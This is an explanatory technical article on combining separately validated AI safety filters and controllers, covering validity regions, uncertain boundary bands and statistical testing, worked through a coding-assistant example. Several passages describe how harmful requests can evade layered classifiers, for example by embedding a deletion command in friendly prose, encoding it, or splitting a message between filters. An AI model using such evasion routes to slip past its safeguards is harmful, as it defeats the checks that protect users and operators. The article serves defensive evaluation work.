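# Combining separately validated AI safety components whose domains of validity overlap at uncertain boundaries

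## What changes when separately validated safety components are combined

AI systems often combine several safety components, which are filters, classifiers or controllers meant to prevent or flag unsafe behaviour. A chat assistant may use one program to screen what users type, another to screen what the model writes back, and a third to inspect code before it runs. A self-driving car may have one controller for staying in its lane and another for keeping its distance from the car ahead. Different teams, sometimes in different companies, build these components and test each one alone. The separate test results help whoever assembles the components judge how safe the whole system is, but they help least with inputs near the edge of what two test teams covered.

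Such layering is current practice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards around a model with strong hacking abilities, including refusals trained into the model, classifiers that monitor the whole system, and offline detection and disruption of threats.

### What filters, classifiers and controllers do

A filter passes, blocks or alters an input or output, for instance by blacking out a card number. A classifier assigns a label or score to a case, such as the probability that a message asks for something harmful. Many filters around language models consist of a classifier and a threshold above which they block the message. Some products bundle several components. *guardscope* (2026) describes LlamaFirewall as combining a detector for jailbreaks (prompts written to talk a model out of its rules), a check that an agent is still pursuing its stated goal, and a scanner for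 insecure code.

Many times a second, a controller reads a machine's state, such as its position and speed, and issues a command to accelerate or steer. Control engineers also use the term "safety filter", but for more than a threshold on a score. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a monitor that checks each proposed command, a fallback policy that can keep the machine safe, and an intervention scheme that overrides the proposed command when the monitor flags it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) points out that language-model guardrails typically supply only the monitor and don't specify what should happen after it flags a problem. A chat assistant can usually just refuse to answer, but a car at speed has no equivalent option.

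### What "validated" means

Engineers call a component validated when they have evidence that it does its job in its intended use. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), guidance from the US standards institute, adopts an international definition in which the evidence concerns requirements "for a specific intended use or application".

The evidence for a filter or classifier is usually an error rate. Testers label a set of cases as harmful or harmless, run the component on them and count its errors. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the component fails to stop, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it stops. Both rates depend as much on the source of the test cases, called the test distribution, as on the component. NIST therefore recommends pairing every accuracy figure with a clearly defined test set that represents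 the conditions of expected use.

Suppose a classifier misses 20 of the 1,000 harmful messages in a test set. Its miss rate on that set is exactly 2%, but a buyer cares about its miss rate on other messages. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed test items, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar items. If the 1,000 messages are a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate in the population runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. That interval accounts for random sampling error but not for kinds of messages that the source does not contain, and a larger sample from the same source would not help.

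For controllers, the evidence can be a proof. Wang and colleagues start with a model of the machine, ẋ = f(x, u), which gives the rate of change of the state x under the command u. They also define a constraint set C of acceptable states and a set U of commands that the machine can carry out. A set S inside C is safe if, from every state in S, some series of commands in U keeps the machine in S. Engineers cannot check every possible trajectory, so they look for a function h that is zero or positive on S and negative elsewhere. If h is smooth enough, they need only check that at every point on the edge of S, where h = 0, some command in U keeps h from falling.

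The worked example is a small car on a race track that can speed up or slow down by at most 1 metre per second each second. A proof for that car covers every state in S, which an error rate cannot do. But the proof is about a model of the car. If worn brakes can slow the real car by only 0.6 metres per second each second, it may leave the track even though the theorem is still true of the equations. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns that small tracking errors do not prove that a model is valid, and that slow perception can void a physical safety guarantee.

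A component may be validated by an error rate, which is an average over a population and allows some failures, or by a proof, which covers every state in a set but depends on its assumptions. An engineer combining either kind with another component has to find out where the evidence for each one holds.

### Validity regions, and the inputs between them

Suppose a company offers a coding assistant that handles chat messages in ordinary language, as well as source code and commands for software tools. The company installs two classifiers to catch harmful inputs. One team validated classifier A on chat messages, and another validated classifier B on source code and tool commands.

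A component's validity region is the set of inputs or states for which its developers claim that the validation evidence holds. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) proposes that developers declare such a region for every component. The paper is about models of physical systems, such as one model of braking on dry asphalt and another for slippery roads. It attaches to each model a domain, a record of its training and validation, and an error criterion. A claim about the model counts only inside that domain and under the stated assumptions.

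V_A and V_B are the domains of validity of the coding assistant's two classifiers. Their overlap, V_A ∩ V_B, contains the inputs for which there is evidence on both classifiers. The coverage gap contains the inputs the assistant receives in use that lie in neither domain. For example, a screenshot of a command falls into the gap if both developers tested only on text.

These definitions are not enough on their own, because validity regions seldom have sharp edges. If V_A is described as "chat messages", it is unclear whether it includes a chat message with a command pasted into it. Similarly, a car whose controller was validated for dry roads has only an estimate of the friction under its tyres, so it can be uncertain whether the controller is operating inside its validity region. The boundary band of a validity region is the set of inputs or states whose membership in that region is uncertain.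 Messages that mix chat and commands lie in the boundary bands of both A and B.

An input in the overlap has validation evidence for both classifiers, whereas an input in the band may turn out to have it for both, one or neither, and nobody can tell which without testing. A mixed message in the band looks like something both classifiers handle, but counting the band as overlap means counting two protections where there may be none.

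Some invented numbers make the example usable:

| Harmful inputs | Share of all harmful inputs | Miss rate of A | Miss rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly chat | 70% | 2% | not measured |
| Clearly commands | 26% | not measured | 3% |
| Chat messages containing commands | 4% | 20% | 25% |

The 2% and 3% come from the developers' own validation, but the 20% and 25% would not appear in either developer's results. Measuring them requires collecting mixed messages and running both classifiers on them, which the example assumes someone has done.

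Out of 10,000 harmful inputs, 7,000 are clearly chat, 2,600 are clearly commands and 400 are mixed. The mixed share is only 4 per cent in present traffic, but people who want to misuse the assistant would send more mixed messages once they noticed how often those get through.

### Three ways to arrange the components

The company still has to decide how to wire the two classifiers together, and the wiring determines which inputs each of them receives.

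The coding assistant can send every input to both classifiers and combine their verdicts with a rule such as "block if either one flags". Kuncheva, Bezdek and Duin (2001) call this classifier fusion in *Decision Templates for Multiple Classifier Fusion*, and they say it assumes that every classifier was trained over the whole input space. That assumption fails for the coding assistant, because classifier A would receive pure source code, on which nobody has tested it. Under the "either one" rule, its untested verdicts could block harmless programs.

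Alternatively, a router can send chat to A and code to B, so that each classifier handles only part of the input space. Kuncheva and colleagues call this classifier selection, because each member counts as an expert in some local area. The textbook chapter *Classifier Selection* recounts that in 1979 Dasarathy and Sheela proposed using different classifiers for different inputs. They paired a linear classifier with one that goes by the most similar known cases, and their composite identified a "conflict domain" among the inputs. Routing keeps each classifier on the kind of input for which its error rate was measured. But the router can also make errors, and it has to send mixed messages somewhere even though neither validation provides evidence about where they should go.

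Components can also run in series, so that one affects what the next receives. Sometimes the earlier component only selects which cases the next one checks. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that uses little compute, reads the model's internal activations on all traffic, and escalates suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a gate scores the prompt, and a second check runs on the model's answer only if that score falls in a middle range. Because the later component receives only selected cases, its error rate on an unselected test set may not carry over. It also cannot catch a harmful case that the earlier component scored as plainly harmless.

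In other series arrangements, the earlier component changes the input itself. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives the examples of a safeguard that scrambles parts of the prompt and one that adds a prefix to it. The next safeguard then receives text that the user never wrote and that its own testers may never have tried.

### What separate validation leaves unknown

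Even people who favour building safety evidence from bounded parts accept that evidence about the parts is not enough. Spotorno and colleagues list the behaviour of the mechanism that chooses between models, the analysis of dependent failures and the validation of the whole system as separate obligations. For the coding assistant, the company cannot tell from the developers' two validations how each classifier behaves in the band, whether the two make mistakes on the same inputs, or how the components affect one another once connected.

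The clearest change is in how the components behave where their domains overlap. Suppose a user writes three friendly paragraphs about a slow laptop, then asks the assistant to run a one-line command that deletes the company's backups. Classifier A was tested on conversation and classifier B on commands, but this message is mostly conversation, with a command as one line in forty. Neither A's 2% miss rate nor B's 3% shows how often they would miss such messages. Including a few mixed messages in A's test set would not have revealed the problem either. If 10 of 1,000 test messages had been mixed and A had missed 2 of them, its overall miss rate would have been about 2.2%, which looks like noise.

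Now suppose the company does test the band and finds that A misses 20% of the 400 mixed messages and B misses 25%, which is 80 and 100 messages. The number that get past both could be anywhere from 0, if the classifiers miss entirely different messages, to 80, if B also misses every message that A misses and so adds no protection in the band. It would be 20 if the errors were independent, but testing each classifier separately doesn't show whether they are. Suppose both developers trained on readable text, and a user encodes the command so that it looks like a string of random letters. Both classifiers are then likely to miss it for the same reason. A shared sensor can have the same effect in physical systems.

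Combined components can cause harm even if each one performs exactly as its developers measured. Suppose the company handles messages that mix prose and code by adding a step that sends the prose to classifier A and the code to classifier B. A message arrives that reads "run this tonight while the backup is switched off", followed by a script that clears out a folder. Each part is routine on its own, so both classifiers correctly approve the text they received, and the assistant deletes the only copy of the payroll records. The failure comes from splitting the message, a step that no developer's validation covered.

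Software engineers have long called this pattern feature interaction. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the settings of an AI agent. One update adds Bob to a group of authorized users, and another makes a bank account available to that group. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

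*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) defines a property as compositional if a system has it whenever each agent in the system has it, and proves that safety is not compositional. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a small counterexample in which two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability alone can reach it together. These proofs show that we cannot, in general, infer that a system is safe because its parts are safe. They do not show how often real combinations fail, and they concern agents that gain abilities by working together.

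If two filters receive the same unaltered input and either can block it, together they let through no more harmful inputs than either would alone, although they may well block more harmless ones. This guarantee no longer holds if one filter rewrites or withholds what the other receives. It doesn't apply to controllers, because they issue commands, whereas a filter can only block. For example, a controller that brakes for an obstacle ahead and one that holds speed because a lorry is close behind can command opposite accelerations at the same moment.

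## Writing down where each component is valid

Before the company can test its two classifiers together, it needs to write down which inputs each developer's evidence covers, precisely enough that two engineers would interpret the description the same way.

To record where a component is valid, its developer first states the claim, which for a classifier is a miss rate and the safety policy that defines a miss. The developer then lists the attributes that might change the result, such as language or length, with the values and combinations of values that the tests included, counts the test cases behind each entry, and marks entries that have few or none. Someone who did not write the record should then use it to sort a new batch of inputs. If that person and the developer sort an input differently, the record's wording is too loose.

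Simulation engineers keep a similar record for their models, called a validity frame. It lists the model's conditions of use, the quantities it predicts, the error its users can tolerate, and the supporting experiments. A braking model may predict stopping distance on dry asphalt to within a metre and be useless for predicting brake temperature on the same road. So "valid on dry asphalt" is incomplete without the quantity being predicted. The domain, test record and error criterion that Spotorno and colleagues want for every model cover much the same information.

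### Lists of attributes and ranges

An operational design domain (ODD) is a carmaker's written description of the conditions under which a system should work. ISO 34503, the international standard for writing one, groups the conditions into scenery (road types, junctions), environment (rainfall, light, connectivity) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). ISO (2023) asks developers to define the domain's boundary objectively, so that they can decide whether a test scenario lies inside it, outside it or at its edge. ISO lists the first edition as the published version. *PAS 1883:2025*, from the British standards body BSI (2025), gives guidance and further examples.

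An ODD records the conditions engineers designed for, so it is not yet a validity region. A manufacturer can list heavy rain without having done any test driving in it, and ISO leaves test procedures out of the standard. ISO also distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", the real conditions in which a vehicle will have to operate, and accepts that no practical ODD will cover all of them.

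In the 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed ODD for each part that contains a trained model. The detailed ODD can include properties a pilot would not list, such as a camera's contrast or the blur from vibration, and its ranges may be narrower than the system's. The coding assistant needs the same distinction because it accepts both chat and code, while the evidence for classifier A covers only chat. EASA has since proposed a set of detailed specifications, in November 2025, and a new issue of the concept paper, in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that developers get no further guidance on how to define these domains, and offers a table format for doing so.

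Combinations are harder to write down than single ranges. Suppose engineers tested a controller at up to 100 km/h on dry roads and up to 60 km/h on wet ones. If they write "speed: 0 to 100; road: dry or wet", they have claimed that the controller is valid at 100 km/h on wet roads. EASA therefore lets the range of one parameter depend on the value of another. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten attributes with three values each give 59,049 combinations, and a test set of 1,000 messages can't cover most of them. EASA's guidance nevertheless requires proof that the domain contains no critical gaps, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026).

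A list also needs a rule for whatever it leaves out. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two such rules in the OpenODD format: restrictive mode excludes anything unlisted, and permissive mode includes it. If the record for classifier A doesn't mention encoded text, permissive mode extends the 2% miss rate to commands disguised as random letters. Restrictive mode is the better default for a safety record because people trying to get past a filter will try the inputs that nobody thought to list.

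A more basic objection to lists, which *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out, is that engineers often turn to machine learning precisely because nobody can fully specify the domain. The paper adds that system-level boundaries do not always match boundaries in the data. For example, a clear afternoon may satisfy every line of an ODD while a low sun produces camera images unlike any in the training set. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that complex domains need richer descriptions than trees of attributes, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes new categories, such as the field of application, so that ODDs can cover general AI systems. For text, a list works well for properties a program can check, such as language, length or file type, but badly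 for the meaning of a message.

### Reference data

A developer can also define the region as all inputs similar to a given set of data. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) is an early step in this direction for aircraft. The difficulty is in defining exactly which inputs count as similar.

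Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, do it with distances. Each recorded operating condition xᵢ gets a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 further away. The overall score of a new condition x is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)),

and x counts as inside if α(x) is at least a threshold ζ. To set ζ, the developers hold back some of the data from inside the domain and decide what share of such conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. Points known to lie outside must score no more than a lower limit ξ. If one scores higher, the procedure narrows the bells that contribute most to its score until it no longer does.

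Suppose engineers have recorded a braking system only at 40 and 60 km/h, and each bell curve has a standard deviation of 5 km/h. The score is about 0.61 at 45 km/h, 0.25 at 50 and 0.01 at 75. With ζ = 0.5 and ξ = 0.1, 45 km/h is inside the domain of validity and 50 is not. A plain range of "40 to 60 km/h" would have included 50, even though the engineers have no data there.

The method finds dependencies between parameters that no expert wrote down. But the budget behind ζ limits only wrongful exclusions. Only the known outside points limit wrongful inclusions, so the region may be too large where the developers have no such points. The method also needs conditions expressed as continuous numbers. A program can turn messages into numbers, but it may give "back up the server" and "wipe the server" similar values. A reference data set shows where someone collected data, but the component may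 not have performed well there.

### Sets of states with a proof

For a controller, the validity region can be the set of states from which engineers have proved that the machine stays safe. For example, a car approaching a wall *d* metres away at speed *v*, with a braking deceleration of *a* m/s², can stop in time if *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. The function *h* = 2*ad* − *v*² is therefore zero or positive on the safe set. If *a* = 1 and *d* = 10, the highest safe speed is about 4.5 m/s. This boundary is exact only for the mathematical model of the car.

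Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the general pattern as an implication. If the model has the proved property, and the assumptions linking the model to the real machine and its surroundings hold, then the real machine has the property too. When engineers write such an assumption and guarantee as a formal pair, they call it a contract. The survey extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance. Of the labels assigned to these assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception, although a controller that misreads its distance to the wall can leave the safe set without any sign of it.

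Li and colleagues also found that many safety guarantees hold only from declared starting states, so two methods that both count as "robust" may cover regions that don't overlap. Anyone combining two controllers therefore needs to know their starting states and sensing assumptions as well as h. One paper in the survey does state its sensing assumption in full. Its safety proof requires that at most k measurements go missing in any window of m.

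### The text of a safety policy

Developers of language-model filters often describe a component by its policy, a text stating what it should block. A policy can refer to purpose and context, which a range of values cannot capture. For example, a policy against "instructions for damaging a computer system without its owner's permission" covers a shell script, a polite question and methods that nobody has invented yet.

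But a policy defines the right answer for each input without showing which inputs the classifier gets right. Two classifiers can share a policy but be tested on entirely different inputs. They can also be tested on the same inputs under different policies. Suppose A's developer counts a question about deleting backups as harmless if the user claims to be an administrator, and B's developer does not. Even if both tested the same message, A's 2% miss rate and B's 3% measure different things, so the classifiers' domains of validity only appear to overlap. The record should therefore list the policy, its version and the threshold at which the classifier blocks beside the miss rate, since changing the policy or the threshold can change the rate.

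For the coding assistant, the company would combine most of these: a list for what a program can check, a policy for what counts as harmful, and the test data as evidence for both.

### Inside, band and outside

A yes/no boundary forces the company to count mixed messages as either inside or outside A's region. If it counts all 400 as inside, the 2% miss rate predicts 8 misses, but A actually misses 80. If it counts them as outside, it ignores the 320 that A catches. Either way, the entry for mixed messages would look as certain as the one for plain chat.

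The company can record three zones instead. The zones depend on every version of the boundary that fits what the developers know, which includes every reasonable reading of its wording and every value within the measurement error. An input is inside the domain if it falls within all of those versions, outside if it falls within none, and in the boundary band otherwise.

In the car example, the brakes may be new (a = 1) or worn (a = 0.6), and the sensor measures the distance to the wall as 10 metres, give or take 1. The car can stop before the wall from 3.3 metres per second in the worst case and from 4.7 in the best. A car at 3 metres per second is therefore inside, one at 5 is outside, and one at 4 is in the band. Christensen and colleagues treat every score below ζ as outside, but an engineer could add a band to their method by treating only scores of ξ or less as outside and scores between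 ξ and ζ, such as the one for 50 km/h, as uncertain.

With two components, the three zones give nine combinations. For example, if an input is inside A's region and in B's band, the company can count on A but not B.

A band can have several causes, and the record should name them because the remedies differ. Vague wording is the easiest to fix. The developer can replace "chat messages" with "chat messages that contain no line that a shell would run". More test data would not clarify the original wording.

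Measurement error can make a boundary uncertain. A better distance sensor or a brake test would narrow the car's uncertain band. The coding assistant has the same problem if the program that detects commands sometimes misses one. Sparse data can also leave a boundary uncertain, even when the terms are clear and the measurements are good, as with a language that appears only three times in the test set. More well-chosen tests would help there.

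Reviewers may still disagree about labels after all of these remedies. One may read "delete last night's logs before the auditors arrive" as housekeeping and another as a cover-up. If three of five reviewers call the message harmful, a majority vote records it as an ordinary harmful case and hides the disagreement. If the company keeps the individual votes, it can report separate miss rates for the cases on which all reviewers agreed and for the rest. A clearer policy may reduce the disagreement, but adding reviewers will mostly just give a better estimate of it.

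Some engineers estimate scope compliance, the probability that an input lies within a model's intended scope. It is one part of the estimate made by an uncertainty wrapper, which is software around a trained model that estimates how far to trust each output. If scope compliance is s for a kind of harmful input and the miss rate within scope is m, the model catches at least a share s × (1 − m) of those inputs, even if it misses everything out of scope. With s = 0.6 and A's 2%, the company could count on catching about 59%. This assumes that the 2% applies to in-scope messages of this kind and that someone has checked the 0.6 against data. Such a probability is useful when the boundary is uncertain because of measurement error or sparse data. It can mislead when the scope is vaguely worded, because there may be no fact about whether the input is in scope.

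### Giving the overlap its own claim

Even with clear boundaries, the company can't simply combine two claims in the region where both apply. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, met this problem when they tried to add up the risks from a self-driving car's perception system. They define classes of dangerous driving, each pairing a scenario with the perception errors that would cause a crash in it. In one class, the car might be waiting to turn left at a junction and fail to detect an oncoming car. In another, it might fail to detect a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Some drives fit both scenarios, so adding the two risks would count those drives twice.

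Their solution is to replace two overlapping classes, i and j, with three that cannot overlap:

| New class | Scenario | Errors that count |
|---|---|---|
| Only i | Sᵢ and not Sⱼ | Eᵢ |
| Only j | Sⱼ and not Sᵢ | Eⱼ |
| Joint | Sᵢ and Sⱼ | Eᵢ or Eⱼ |

Each class then gets its own upper limit on risk, and the limits add up to a limit for the whole component. The joint class needs evidence from drives in which both scenarios occur at once.

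Listing the errors as "Eᵢ or Eⱼ" could leave out an error that is harmless in either scenario alone and dangerous only when the two scenarios coincide. The company saw such a case when it split the payroll message into a harmless sentence and a harmless script. Salay and colleagues require a separate claim, for every class, that its list of errors covers all the dangerous ones. Engineers can't carry that claim over from the two original classes, so they have to establish it again for the joint class.

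Salay and colleagues also keep a residual class for drives that fit none of the scenarios. They mention that its limit could be based on a US government catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, leaving 0.6%. They note that this assumes crashes by human drivers are a guide to crashes by automated ones. The coding assistant's company has no such catalogue of misuse, but it still needs the residual class. If it defined A's region as "everything that is not code", it would be assuming a 2% miss rate for screenshots that nobody had measured.

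### The records for the coding assistant

The company can now write three records. Mixed messages, which used to lie in the bands of both classifiers, now get their own region with a narrower band around it. The company sent the same 400 harmful mixed messages to both developers, and each sent back only a total.

| | A alone | B alone | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | English chat with no code or commands | Code and tool commands with no prose except comments | Readable English prose with at least one command |
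| Band | Prose that describes a command without giving it | Long comments that read like requests | Commands with typing errors that might still run |
| Outside | Encoded text, images, everything unlisted | The same | The same |
| Harmful test cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Misses | 20 (2%) | 30 (3%) | A: 80 (20%); B: 100 (25%); both: unknown |
| Share of harmful inputs | 70% | 26% | 4% |

The last row describes the traffic rather than the classifiers, and the company should keep it separate. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) shows why with the example of a car that drives at constant speed along a straight, one-lane road and must brake for stationary objects. If the road has fewer than one object per 100 km, and the car fails to brake in time for fewer than one object in 1,000, it will average fewer than one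 collision per 100,000 km. On a similar road with ten times as many objects, the engineers would need a new count of objects but could keep the braking evidence. The company can likewise update the 4% when more mixed messages arrive. It can keep the 20% and 25% only if the new messages resemble the 400 in the test, which may not be true of messages from people trying to get past the filters.

With separate regions, the company can also set a target for the mixed messages, much as Salay and colleagues divide their total limit, as a risk budget, among the classes. Suppose at most 250 of every 10,000 harmful inputs may get through. Counting only A's verdicts on chat and only B's on commands, the company expects 140 misses on chat and 78 on commands. That leaves 32 for the mixed region, or 8% of its 400 messages. Anywhere from 0 to 80 of those 400 may get past both classifiers, so the company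 can't tell whether it meets the target until it compares the two sets of verdicts message by message.

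## Testing the boundary between two validated domains

The company could treat mixed messages as a separate region only because someone had collected 400 of them. An ordinary test set would have contained far fewer. If 4% of harmful inputs are mixed, a random sample of 1,000 harmful inputs contains about 40, give or take a dozen.

### How many cases the band needs

Suppose a new version of classifier A misses none of those 40. Let p be its true miss rate on mixed messages. If the cases are independent, the chance of catching all 40 is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which shrinks as p grows. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject solves

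(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072.

A perfect score on 40 cases therefore still allows a miss rate of 7.2% at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the company needs so many cases, n, that a classifier with a 1% miss rate would have at most a 5% chance of a clean result:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

That means testing 299 mixed messages without a miss. It would take about 7,500 randomly sampled harmful inputs to get that many. If one message in a thousand is harmful, finding those 7,500 inputs would require sorting through about 7.5 million messages.

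Similar calculations give the number of cases for other target rates, and for tests with one or two misses.

| Misses in the test | Cases to show a rate below 10% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 | 6,294 |

The company's own target is looser, allowing at most 8% of mixed messages to get past both classifiers. With 400 test messages, the company can claim to meet this target at 95% confidence if no more than 22 get past both. If 30 did, the sample rate would be 7.5%, but the company couldn't rule out a true rate above 8%.

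The same arithmetic applies to controllers, with test runs in place of messages. *CORE-RL* (2026), on testing learned controllers, calculates that about 45 runs without a failure show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. It suggests starting with a few runs and adding more only while a pass still looks feasible. This saves effort, but the usual formula assumes that testers fixed the number of runs in advance. A team that keeps adding runs and stops at the first passing result will pass bad controllers more often than the stated confidence level allows, unless it uses a bound that accounts for checking the results repeatedly.

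All these figures also assume independent cases. Suppose the company writes 30 mixed messages and makes ten versions of each. If the verdicts on versions of the same message have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 cases carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. A test with no misses would then be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 5%, instead of 1%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks for a sufficient sample, test inputs that represent deployment, and results that generalize beyond the particular prompts. Zero misses on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public benchmark, would put the miss rate below 0.57%, but only for similar prompts.

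Testers may also want to estimate how often messages in the band would trigger a kind of failure they haven't yet seen. A classic method, due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is to divide the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of cases tested. If the company sorts A's 80 misses into kinds and 12 kinds appear only once, then about 12 in 400, or 3%, of mixed messages would trigger a new kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) derives an upper bound on this share that holds no matter when the testers stop.

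### Oversampling the band and reweighting

Instead of waiting for mixed messages to turn up, the company can go and look for them. Say it tests A on 500 harmful chat messages and 500 harmful mixed ones, and A misses 10 and 100. The raw miss rate is 11%, but no real traffic is half mixed. Among the harmful inputs that are either chat or mixed, chat makes up 94.6% and mixed messages 5.4%, so A's miss rate on them is

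0.946 × 2% + 0.054 × 20% ≈ 3.0%.

A random sample of 1,000 such inputs would have included about 54 mixed messages, so the 20% figure for those messages would have had a margin of error of 11 percentage points. With 500 mixed messages, the margin is 3.5 points, but the margin for chat widens slightly, from 0.9 to 1.2 points.

Statisticians call the general method importance sampling. The tester picks case x with probability q(x) instead of its natural probability p(x), and multiplies each miss by p(x)/q(x). According to *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), the ideal q would pick only cases that the classifier gets wrong. Testers can't identify those cases without labelling them first, so they have to guess where the errors are. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on language models for code,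 compares several such designs, some with separate groups like the two above and some with a different probability for each case.

This is the method to start with if a program can easily pick out band cases, because it measures real messages. It assumes that the 4% is right and that every kind of band case has some chance of being selected. If the program recognises only common shell commands, messages with rare ones never enter the sample, and weighting cannot correct for their absence. The weights also go out of date. If mixed messages grew to a fifth of the harmful inputs A receives, its overall miss rate would rise from 3.0% to 5.6% even if A itself did not change.

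The company should also oversample harmless mixed messages. Administrators routinely paste commands into chat, and a false alarm rate measured on one collection of harmless text may not hold for another.

### Matched pairs

A 20% miss rate on mixed messages might be due to the commands in them, or to the messages being longer or more technical than plain chat. To test whether the commands are the cause, the company can take a harmful chat message and write a second version that makes the same request with a command in it, changing as little else as possible.

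Suppose it writes 200 pairs. A catches the plain version but misses the mixed one in 38 pairs, does the reverse in 2, misses both in 2 and catches both in the rest. In total, A misses 4 plain versions and 40 mixed ones. The evidence that the command has an effect comes from the 40 pairs with different verdicts, because a split of 38 to 2 would be very unlikely if adding the command made no difference.

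In other pairs the correct answer flips, as when a user asks how to wipe their own server in one message and somebody else's in the other, in nearly the same words. A classifier that reacts to the word "wipe" gets one of the two wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the company Astroware AI on its own input classifier, traces such pairs to 2020 work on general text classifiers by Kaushik and colleagues and by Gardner and colleagues. Astroware generated a harmless partner for each harmful subcategory in its policy, with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent, and used the pairs mainly as training data.

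Pairs are worth the effort once the company suspects a particular attribute. Comparing them is only valid if the edit changes nothing else that matters, which is hard to achieve in text, since adding a command also makes a message longer. Because somebody chose which messages to edit, the 20% rate among the 200 mixed versions may not match the rate in traffic. Astroware notes that prompts a language model writes freely tend to be tidy and uniform, which makes a classifier look more accurate than it is on real users' messages.

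### Training a classifier to tell the two test sets apart

Sometimes nobody can name the attribute that separates two domains. The company can then mix A's and B's test cases in equal numbers and train a third classifier to guess which set each case came from. If p_A(x) and p_B(x) are the densities of the two sets around an input x, an ideal classifier of this sort gives

D(x) = p_A(x) / (p_A(x) + p_B(x)).

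A score near 1 means x resembles A's test cases, and a score near 0 means it resembles B's. The company runs the new classifier over unlabelled traffic, collects the inputs that score between, say, 0.3 and 0.7, and has people label them.

But D is only a ratio, so a kind of message that makes up 5% of both test sets scores 0.5, and so does one that makes up 0.001% of both, even though the first lies in the overlap and the second may lie in the coverage gap. The company therefore needs a separate check on how close each input is to any test data, and could use the distance score that Christensen and colleagues devised for operating conditions.

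The method also assumes that the two sets differ in content, not just layout. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a classifier that used features of a language model's internal activations to identify which of 18 prompt datasets a sample came from, with 96.6% accuracy. When sets are this easy to tell apart, few inputs score near 0.5, and those that do may share only formatting. If all of B's test cases begin with a dollar sign and none of A's do, the classifier will learn to tell them apart by the dollar sign. Converting both sets to the same layout first removes at least the obvious cues.

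### Searching for the failure boundary

A tester can often move a physical system step by step towards failure. For the car approaching a wall, the uncertain band ran from 3.3 to 4.7 metres per second. An engineer can test the car at 4.0 with a soft barrier in place of the wall. If the car stops in time, the next test is at 4.35, and if not, at 3.65. Four runs narrow the band from 1.4 metres per second to less than 0.1. This assumes that a car that can stop from one speed can stop from every lower speed, and that the brakes and the road surface stay the same between runs.

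Text has no such order, so a search program changes many things at once, such as the command's wording, its position, and the number of lines of prose around it. The program keeps the changes that lead to misses and tries variations on them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates very low error rates in language models, does this in rounds. In each round, the program draws cases, checks which fail, and shifts its sampling towards cases like those. At the end, it estimates how common failures are under the original distribution by weighting each one by p/q, its probability under that distribution divided by its probability under the shifted one.

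Without reweighting, the number of failures a search finds doesn't measure how often they occur. If a program searching for misses finds 50 in 100 tries, that doesn't mean A has a 50% miss rate. Reweighting gives an unbiased estimate only if the search distribution q is above zero wherever failures can occur, so *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* mixes some of the original distribution p into the search. If a tenth of the draws come from p, no failure can get a weight above 10.

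The estimate can still be poor. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples from an altered model that fails more often; one illustrative batch had 124 failures among 1,024 outputs. It warns that the reweighted estimate varies widely when a few failures have most of the weight, and that a batch of feasible size can miss failures of the original model that the altered one rarely produces. It uses extrapolation for its main estimate and the reweighted estimate as a cross-check.

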